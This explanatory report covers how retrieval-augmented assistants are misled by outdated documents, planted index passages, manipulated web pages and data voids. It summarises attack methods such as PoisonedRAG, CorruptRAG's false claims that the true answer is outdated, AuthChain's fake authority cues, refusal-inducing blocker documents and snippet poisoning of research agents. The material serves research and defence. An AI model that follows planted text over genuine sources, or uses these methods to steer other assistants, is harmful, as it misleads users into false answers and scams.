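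A search often returns both the current and outdated versions of a document. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this situation, built from monthly copies of Wikipedia beginning with June and July 2024. Software compared each article with its previous version, sentence by sentence, and a small trained model picked out the edits that changed a fact. A language model then wrote a question for each change, with the current and outdated answers. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine holding 219,463 current and old documents.

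With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. The researchers then lowered the scores of older documents to favour current ones. This cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document to 70%.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave each model one passage with the right answer and three others that varied. The prompt included the current date, each passage's last-modified time, and instructions to prefer the newest information. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly when the other three passages were irrelevant, but 81% when one of them was outdated. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 88% to 69%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 54%. Wrong or misleading answers rose from about 5% to 15% in the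 largest model and to between 19% and 20% in the other two.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the best order differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the newest passage first (88% correct, against 74% with the newest last). Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the newest last (62%, against 41% with the newest first). An order tuned for one model may therefore reduce accuracy when an operator switches to another.

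HoH probably makes retrieval harder than it is on the open web. Its outdated documents are earlier versions of the same article, often identical except for one fact, whereas old web pages differ more from new ones.

### Newer models

The models in HoH date from 2024, and more recent evidence suggests that the best models have become much better at choosing between two versions. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer revision of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and an added collection date. The collection date records only when someone fetched the copy, so it has no bearing on which revision is newer. When the older revision carried the collection date that matched the question, the share of newer answers from five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points on 595 pages. For Qwen2.5-72B,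 it fell from 77% to 28%.

The same swap changed the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by no more than 2.3 points on 128 pages. Memory doesn't explain this, because without the pages the two models gave the right answer at most 22% and 8% of the time. Written-out reasoning may partly explain it, since it cut the loss in one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 30 points to 11. But another open model that reasons, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 52 points.

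The results are different when the model receives only the outdated version. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the newest model that Ahmed and colleagues tested. On its own, it gave the current answer to at least 92% of the questions in every subject, but one outdated document flipped 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. The rates were lower in the other subjects, where the samples were smaller: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Newer models start with more correct answers, but in medicine GPT-5.5 lost about as large a share of them as the older models did. Nobody has published the same test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. If they behave as they did with Wikipedia revisions, an operator using them might do better to retrieve both versions, with their dates, than to risk filtering out the right one.

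### A corpus that changed and still answered

A corpus can change greatly and still support the same answers. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. They took 203 questions from Stack Overflow and split the answers into 640 key facts. They searched copies of ten software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own repository shrank by 67% over that year, but the later copies still supported all but one of the 640 facts.

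Most of the material had moved or had equivalents elsewhere. LangChain's repository supplied 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025, while related projects such as LlamaIndex supplied more. For one question about an import error, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26.

This is good evidence that old questions can still be answered after documentation is reorganised, but weaker evidence that the answers are still right. The key facts came from the original Stack Overflow answers, and an AI judge checked whether the new copies supported them. If a better method had replaced an old one but some repository still described the old one, the fact would still have counted as supported. In a corpus with many reversals, outdated descriptions like this mislead the model.

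A rough formula separates harmless from harmful ageing:

share of answers spoiled ≈ c × r × f

Here c is the share of questions whose right answer has changed, r is the chance that the outdated passage reaches the model without the current one, and f is the chance that the model follows it over its own correct answer. Suppose c is 5% and r is 50%, both invented, and f is the 30% measured for Llama in medicine. Outdated passages then spoil about 0.75% of answers. If a reform changes the answer to 40% of the questions, the figure rises to 6%. If documents only move from one place to another, c is close to zero, and even large changes to the corpus do almost no harm. The formula overstates the damage when the model doesn't know the current answer, because the outdated passage then isn't replacing a correct answer.

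The value of c varies greatly by subject. In the broadcasters' test, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. These problems include more than outdated information, but the difference is consistent with fast-changing facts causing more errors.

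Software may also have a lower f, as the flip rates in the stale-document study suggest, possibly because old and new instructions can each be right for their own version. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a programmer asking about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. An ordinary search also returned pages for versions 14 and 16. The version 16 page marks the function as deprecated, so relying on the newest page would have given the wrong answer.

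### Weighting passages by age

The obvious repair is to lower the score of a passage as it ages. A simple version is

score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of two years, a passage loses half its score every two years. Take an old page with a similarity of 0.86 and an age of three years, and a newer one with a similarity of 0.80 and an age of six months:

old page: 0.86 × 2^(−3/2) ≈ 0.30

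newer page: 0.80 × 2^(−0.5/2) ≈ 0.67

The newer page now scores much higher than the older one. A page only two and a half months newer would make up the gap between similarities of 0.80 and 0.86. Among passages on the same subject, the formula nearly sorts by date.

If the old page falsely carries today's date, its score returns to 0.86 and it ranks above the newer page. Any date within the last eight and a half months would be enough. Moving files to a new server can also give old pages a new date, so this can happen without an attacker.

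Discounting pages by age can also rank an old but still valid page too low. Suppose scores halve with every two years of age, and a ten-year-old safety rule that is still current matches the question with a similarity of 0.90. Its score is 0.90 × 2^(−5), or about 0.03. A six-month-old newsletter that barely mentions the subject, with a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.34 and ranks higher.

Adding the similarity and age terms instead of multiplying them limits this damage. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) gives similarity a weight of 0.7 and age 0.3. With these weights and the same two-year half-life, the safety rule scores 0.64 and the newsletter 0.53, so the rule ranks higher. But the falsely dated page still outranks the newer one, 0.90 to 0.81.

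The weights also need tuning for each collection. Grofsky chose the default half-life of 14 days for security logs. On a log of 849,579 events, the default settings never brought the newest relevant item into the top ten, but a tuned weight always did. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, tuning raised the success rate from zero to 60%.

An and colleagues measured how much favoring recent pages harms the ranking of old but valid ones. They scored rankings from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the correct passages were nearer the top. One recency-weighted method, TempRALM, raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but cut the score on unchanging facts from 61 to 40. The test on unchanging facts was harsh because the researchers had given its passages random dates. They avoided the trade-off by searching automatically for better instructions for the re-ranker, and found one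 that scored 78 on changing facts and 61 on unchanging ones.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether re-ranking protects the final answer. Their score weighted a document's similarity and year equally and added a small bonus for wording about one rule superseding another. Each question had one current and two outdated documents in the index. With correct dates, re-ranking reduced flipped answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across the four combinations of model (Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4o) and field (medicine or law). The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four.

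This gain is modest, since more than half of the previously correct answers still flipped. In a more idealised test, re-ranking had reduced flips to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model, so tests on tidy collections can overstate how well re-ranking works.

Without dates, the benefit shrank to between 1 and 4 points in three combinations, and the fourth became slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document in any subject, which was worse than ignoring dates. An attacker can exploit the bonus for wording about supersession by writing that the true answer is outdated.

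A document's age is only a proxy for whether it applies to the question. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) includes legal questions about events before an amendment, where using the current law instead of the older version gives a wrong answer. An index can handle such cases if it stores the period in which each version applies and filters by the date in the question. When Oh and colleagues had a program select the latest revision available on that date, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 15 to 31 points higher than when the model was given both revisions. This method requires identifying which documents are versions of the same thing, which is easy for a Wikipedia page but much harder for two memos by different departments.

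## False documents planted in a retrieval index

Someone who plants a false document can choose which question an assistant gets wrong and what answer it gives, whereas outdated documents mislead it by accident. For example, a supplier that wanted a company's purchasing assistant to name its product as the approved one would only have to get a suitable passage into the collection the assistant searches.

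### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k results for the target question, because the model receives only those results from the index. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the answer the attacker wants. The researchers checked this second condition by giving a model the planted text alone, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside genuine passages.

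If r is the chance that the text reaches the top-k, and a is the chance that the model then gives the wanted answer,

attack success rate ≈ r × a

so an attack fails if either factor is close to zero. Zou and colleagues showed this on an index of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Texts that merely repeated the question always reached the top five, but the model gave the wanted answer only 3% of the time, since the texts didn't contain it. Texts tuned only to force the answer out of the model never reached the top five, and they succeeded 2% of the time.

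A planted text has to match the question and support the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which gives no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts, one for each condition.

Fluent false passages succeeded on 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set, even with nothing added to improve their ranking. A false article written only for human readers could therefore mislead an assistant too.

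### Why a handful of documents is enough

If a system retrieves five documents for each query, five planted documents can be all the retrieved text the model receives, even if they make up only 0.0005% of an index of a million.

A planted passage reaches the top k results by outscoring genuine ones. If the best genuine passage scores 0.84, five planted ones scoring above that push every genuine passage out of the top five. Adding a million passages about other subjects would not change these scores, so the planted text competes only with passages that closely match the question, and there may be few of those. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the top five passages retrieved for 50 questions in a system with no planted texts. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant.

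Zou and colleagues also tested a much larger index of 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With five planted texts per question, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

The system retrieved a planted text for only three of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who reruns a standard set of test questions after each update would therefore miss the attack unless the set included the question the attacker targeted.

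### PoisonedRAG

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions contains real search queries, HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages collected by the Bing search engine. Their indexes held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, respectively. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked a wrong answer and wrote five texts supporting it. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not see the index, the retrieval software or the model.

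With the planted texts in the index, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of the HotpotQA items and 91% of the MS-MARCO items. Without them, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Across all eight models tested, the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the attacker's intended answer appears anywhere in the output, so a model that mentioned the false claim only to reject it would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues checked the scoring by reading five models' answers to the Natural Questions items. Their counts ranged from one point above the automatic figure to five points below it, so the scoring rule made little difference for those models. It could matter more for newer models if they are more likely to point out that their sources disagree.

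When a system retrieves only five passages (k = 5), the planted texts can fill the whole context. Retrieving more passages dilutes them. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. But Bin Munir and colleagues, who also planted five texts and retrieved 50 passages, measured success rates of 87% on HotpotQA, 67% on Natural Questions and 64% on MS-MARCO. In their tests, the share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and a reduced index, either of which could explain the higher rate on HotpotQA. The success rate evidently depends heavily on the system under attack.

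### Attacks with a single document

Five planted texts can mislead a model by outnumbering the genuine ones, but a single text has to do so even though other passages contradict it. When Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate on four GPT models fell to between 52% and 83%.

The CorruptRAG attack exploits the contradiction between a planted text and the genuine passages. The attacker writes that the true answer is outdated and that newer information supports the false one. This gives the model a reason to discount every genuine passage, because each one repeats the supposedly outdated answer. With one such text per question, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions.

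CorruptRAG exploits a model's preference for recent information. Operators want the model to accept a real notice that the leave policy changed in March, but a false notice can use the same words. Telling the model to prefer the newest information helps with outdated documents but may make this attack easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they deleted individual words such as "outdated" or "latest", so a filter for those words would not stop it.

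By the earlier formula, nearly all of CorruptRAG's gain over PoisonedRAG came from persuading the model. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the single PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 99% of questions and succeeded on 69%, so *a* was about 0.70. The CorruptRAG text reached the top five for 98% of questions and succeeded on 97%, so *a* was about 0.99.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that plants a document covering every element of a target question and the connections between them. To make the document seem authoritative, the attack adds a recent date and the supposed backing of a suitable institution. Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of questions in HotpotQA, 81.5% in MS-MARCO and 77.8% in Natural Questions.

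A separate experiment measured the effect of the authority cues. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, and gave three GPT models a mixture of true and false documents. When three quarters of the documents were true, plain false documents succeeded 2.5% of the time with GPT-4o. Adding the authority cues raised this to 46.1%. GPT-4o therefore often accepted a false claim that seemed to have official support, even when its training and most of the documents contradicted it.

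The most recent of these attacks, from *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), combines both ideas. A language model writes a short account of how the accepted answer changed. The account acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. In the paper's example, the account claims that newly catalogued studio contracts led film archives to credit a role to a different actor.

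The table gives the range of success rates across the models in each study.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | Models | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | Four GPT models | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
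| CorruptRAG, two versions (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | Four GPT models | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| AuthChain (*One Shot Dominance*) | 1 | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| ToxicRAG (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | Four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The attacks can't be ranked from these rows because the studies used different models, indexes and, in some cases, questions. Lu and colleagues reran the older attacks on their own set-up with one document each. CorruptRAG's two versions succeeded on 28% to 77% of questions, and AuthChain on 53% to 83%. In twelve comparisons, ToxicRAG tied with its best rival once and beat it by up to 11 percentage points in the others.

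ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is uncertain because its own success rate varied between experiments by more than most of its leads. Lu and colleagues ran it again with Llama-3-8B, apparently with the same settings, when they compared retrieval models. It succeeded on 71% of Natural Questions items, compared with 88% in the main experiment, and on 70% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 80%.

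The indexes in the main ToxicRAG experiment were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers added 100 planted passages to between 115 and 127 genuine ones, so almost half the index was false. For HotpotQA, a third of the index was false. Only in the MS-MARCO index, with 9,139 genuine passages, were about 1% of the passages planted, and ToxicRAG did worst on that index. A planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the MS-MARCO questions, which largely explains the lower success rate. ToxicRAG's documents might reach the top five even less often in a larger index with more genuine passages on each subject. Lu and colleagues varied the size of the HotpotQA index up to 100,000 passages and found that ToxicRAG's success changed less than CorruptRAG's, but they did not test the full collections.

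### Making the system refuse

An attacker may want the assistant to give no answer. A restaurant owner could want an AI summary to leave out bad reviews, or an employee could want to hide customer complaints. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document can make a system refuse a question it would otherwise answer.

A planted document that makes an assistant refuse to answer is harder to notice than one that makes it give a false answer, because assistants often refuse for ordinary reasons and "I don't know" contains no claim, such as a date, that a user could check against another source. The genuine passages are still in the index, and most of them still reach the model.

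The blocker has to meet the same retrieval condition as any other planted text, and in these tests it did so more than 97% of the time. To meet the second condition, the researchers used an automated search that changed the document's wording a little at a time, asked the system the question after each change, and kept the changes that moved the reply closer to a refusal. They sought refusals based on too little information, a safety concern, or a risk of misleading the user.

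In tests on six small and medium-sized open models, blocker documents stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the question set and the kind of refusal. Models with higher scores on a general safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, possibly because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse.

The search would be hard to carry out against many real systems. It took about 160 rounds on average, with 32 new versions of the document in each, so blocking one question took roughly 5,000 edits and queries. If a company rebuilds its index every night and the attacker can test one version a day, the search would take 14 years. An attacker could practise on a copy of the system, but it would probably need to use the same model. When Shafran and colleagues used a blocker made for one of the six models on another, it worked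 at most 19% of the time.

They also made blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. The blockers prevented answers to three questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These samples are too small to show whether stronger models resist better.

A simpler method puts an explicit instruction to refuse in the document. Without any search, it blocked answers to up to 90% of questions on some models. But it works only if the model obeys instructions it finds in documents, which developers now try to prevent.

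### Who can write to the source

All these attacks assume that the attacker can add a text to the index. How realistic that is depends on the source.

Usually only staff, contractors and anyone who has stolen one of their passwords can edit a company wiki. Zou and colleagues include insiders among the possible attackers, though an insider risks being identified because most wikis record who made each edit. *One Shot Dominance* notes that its results come from public collections and may not apply to private ones with strict access controls.

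Even a private index can contain text written by outsiders. Shafran and colleagues give customer feedback and network logs as examples. If a company indexes its support tickets so that the assistant can learn from past cases, any customer can add a passage by opening a ticket. Restricting who can edit the company wiki does not prevent this, because anyone who can write to one of the index's sources can add text to the index.

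On a support forum, anyone who registers can usually post. Moderators look for spam and abuse, and a polite, fluent but wrong answer about a device setting doesn't look like either. Shafran and colleagues point out that a site can detect a burst of fake reviews, particularly from new accounts, but a single extra review is unremarkable. This is the main reason single-document attacks are a more serious threat than PoisonedRAG in its original form.

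Anyone can also edit most of Wikipedia, but other editors may soon undo the change. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the operator indexes a page before editors remove the false text, the assistant will keep using that text until the next refresh.

The researchers added complete passages to their own copies of the index, which is easier than planting them in practice. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article can't control where the indexing software will split it, and a split in the wrong place could separate the part that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. The attacker could reduce this risk by writing something shorter, but these studies don't measure how often a real edit would get past Wikipedia's editors and stay intact when the article is split.

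Assistants that search the open web pose a separate and probably larger problem, because an attacker who controls a website can publish on it without anyone's permission.

### Must the attacker know the question?

In the standard experiments, the attacker knows the exact question in advance. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption for systems that fill in standard questionnaires or use a fixed set of questions. Employees and customers, however, word their questions in many different ways.

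The answer-changing attacks mostly still work when the question is reworded. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. AuthChain lost at most six points on any model and sometimes gained a few. CorruptRAG still succeeded on at least 74% of reworded questions. This is to be expected with similarity search. An attacker has to guess what people will ask about, which is easy for a topic such as parental leave, but does not have to guess their wording.

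A text planted to change the answer to one question is less likely to change the answers to other questions on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a planted text claiming that we live in the 19th century. The simpler version of their attack, CorruptRAG, changes the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In their second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as general information about the subject so that it would also affect related questions.

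Other researchers have tried to design attacks that work without knowing the question in advance. Xu and colleagues counted 64 papers mainly about attacks on RAG systems and classed 31 of them as having broad targets, such as future questions that the attacker cannot know. That count includes attacks that extract private data, so it overstates the amount of work on false answers. Some of these methods tune a few texts to rank well for many questions about a concept. Another invents likely users and generates the questions they might ask.

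The attack succeeds less often when the user has already discussed related topics with the model. *One Shot Dominance* describes a test in which the user had three related exchanges with GPT-3.5 before asking the target question. AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier exchanges may have contained support for the correct answer.

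### From small question sets to working systems

Much of the evidence comes from tests on a few hundred short factual questions. With 100 questions, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Some studies also share test material. *One Shot Dominance* used the test questions from PoisonedRAG, and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on PoisonedRAG's questions and planted documents. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than if each had used its own questions.

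Results can also differ widely when the set-up looks the same. Zhang and colleagues and *One Shot Dominance* both limited PoisonedRAG to one text, used the same retrieval model, gave GPT-4o the top five passages and asked 100 MS-MARCO questions. The first study measured a success rate of 61% and the second 25%. Differences in the questions sampled and the wording of the planted texts may explain the gap. A success rate from one of these papers is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for any particular system.

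Deployed systems often add a re-ranker, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary one to stop these attacks. It scores passages by how well they answer the question, and the attacker wrote the planted passage to answer it directly. The closest test in the PoisonedRAG paper used two designs that check retrieved passages for relevance or usefulness. The attack still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions, a rate 12 to 23 percentage points lower than against the basic system.

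When Zou and colleagues tested an agent that reasons in steps and decides what to look up, the attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. One possible reason is that the agent writes its own search phrases, which match the planted text less closely than the user's question does. Many current products also plan their own searches.

The largest gap in this evidence is in the models tested. The newest in the table are small open models, and the strongest date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra are much better at choosing between two versions of a page, but GPT-5.1 still adopted most of Lai and Huang's false answers about events after its training cutoff. For a company's own leave policy or a product released last week, even a stronger model can check a false claim only against the other retrieved passages.

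An average over randomly chosen questions may also understate the danger from a patient attacker. The researchers generally wrote their texts without seeing how the target system responded, but an attacker with access to the assistant can plant a text, check whether the answer changes, and revise the text if it doesn't. Attackers can also pick questions that few genuine passages cover, so that a single false passage has little competition.

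## Manipulated web pages and news that AI systems read

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, temporarily lost $136 billion in value, according to a widely quoted estimate.

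The sequence of events is well documented, but the role of automated trading is inferred. Some trading firms already used programs that read news and social media, and the speed of the fall suggests that software did much of the selling. But people also read Twitter and could have sold first. Programs that follow only prices could then have joined in, or withdrawn their offers to buy, without processing the tweet. No public account traces the first sell orders to particular programs.

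The hackers had to break into an account that traders trusted. An assistant that searches the web also reads pages that nobody has vetted, so an attacker may only need to publish a web page.

### How an assistant chooses what to read

When someone asks a search-connected assistant for the best antivirus program, the model writes one or more search phrases and sends them to a search engine. The engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a title, address and snippet for each. The model either answers from the snippets or first opens some of the pages and reads them. Research agents, which write long reports with sources, repeat this many times and use what they have read to decide what to search for next.

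An outsider can try to get a new page into the ranked list. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation when the aim is to appear in AI answers, and much of it is ordinary advertising. It does harm when a seller rewrites a page to make a flawed product seem better supported than it is, as *SafeGEO* (2026) describes. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search engines filter out the older tricks for gaming search rankings, but that text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

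A misleading page can influence an AI system's report even when it ranks low in the search results. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents ten results per search, some of them misleading. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66% of reports when the misleading documents were at the top of the list and 65% when they were at the bottom.

An outsider can also add text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three open research agents on 176 questions across eleven topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for eleven questions comparing products. An attacker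 who finds such a page doesn't have to guess the user's question or the agent's search phrases.

The researchers simulated an attack by altering search results before they reached the agent, without changing the real web. For each topic, they took the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its snippet to recommend something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca.

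As with a document planted in an index, the agent had to retrieve the false text and then use it in its report. Co-STORM's searches returned the altered page for 61% of the questions, and 51% of those reports mentioned the invention, so the attack succeeded about 31% of the time. Across the three agents, 38% to 51% of the reports whose searches returned the altered page mentioned the invention. The range was still 30% to 53% when the agents read whole Reddit threads with the false text at the very end, where it made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The rate also varied by subject. Depending on the agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports whose searches returned the altered page, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%.

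All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer products may be harder to manipulate. These products also differ in how much they rely on user-written material, which made up 12% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and about 0.4% (3 of 748) of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of medical supplement forums reported attempts at this attack and changed their moderation practices. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then tested 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. The searches returned the altered text for 22% of the questions, and 10% of all the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

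### Subjects on which almost nothing else exists

AI systems are easiest to manipulate on data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this in 2026. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and cited a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Gemini then repeated his invented ranking to other people. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the work took about 20 minutes, and the topic was easy to dominate because Google's data show essentially no searches for it.

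An attacker would find it much harder to replace the usual answer about the best-selling car. But a well-covered category gives less protection against an invented product, because every page about that product comes from the attacker. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

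Fraudsters use the same opening to publish false customer-service numbers. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search had directed people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) described travellers who lost thousands of dollars after Google displayed fake numbers. Narrow questions can be obscure even when they concern a well-known subject such as an airline. If the airline has no page listing a refund telephone number for a particular country, a fraudster's page may be the closest match.

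A test of shopping questions supports this explanation. The company Podqi asked three assistants about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These shops impersonated real retailers, reused the names of defunct ones or sold knock-offs. They appeared more often in answers about smaller brands and regional websites, as one would expect if genuine pages were scarce.

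Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The test doesn't distinguish shops that set out to influence AI answers from shops that just ranked well in ordinary search, but the customer loses money either way. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver had also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers (TechSpot's *PSA*), including copies of well-known brands' websites that had closed and so no longer competed with the copies.

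### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)). The group called this tactic "LLM grooming".

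NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit the next month. It put 15 false claims from the network to ten chatbots, phrasing each one as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim and 48% debunked it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site.

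| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, three wordings each | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two tests' results differ far less on links than on repeated claims. Some of the gap on repeated claims comes from the wording of the prompts, because a third of NewsGuard's imitated someone who wanted help spreading the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation, and of not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules. The later test used fewer chatbots, and their developers had almost seven weeks to react to the publicity. In an informal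 retest that November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested (UTS (2025)).

The researchers attribute the links to data voids. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from the questions on details found only in Pravda stories. The three questions on widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. If the network had broadly corrupted the chatbots, its sites should have appeared in those answers too.

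This evidence is reasonable, but the sample is small. Copilot produced almost all the links, and it gave only 24 answers to the three widely debunked claims. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 had other origins, perhaps other websites, training data or fabrication by the model. NewsGuard had warned that blocking Pravda's sites would leave the same claims available elsewhere, because Pravda copies its stories from other outlets (Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*).

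The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. "Grooming" covers getting false claims into either a model's training data or search results, and a link in an answer is mainly evidence of the latter. A propagandist can get false claims into search results by filling a void. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through so many fringe sites that AI systems pick them up from ordinary search results. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject. Under both explanations, the risk should be greatest for narrow questions that reputable outlets haven't covered. The two sides differ on the remedy, and Alyukov and colleagues mainly favor more good reporting on neglected subjects.

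### Tests of search agents

Researchers can measure the model's part in these failures by adding a false page to its search results. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 such cases, covering false facts, advertising, biased material, harmful advice and hidden commands. Each case adds one unreliable page to five genuine results. The attack success rate ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, when it received the results of a single search, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it could choose its own searches. These rates are probably higher than for typical bad pages, because the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model.

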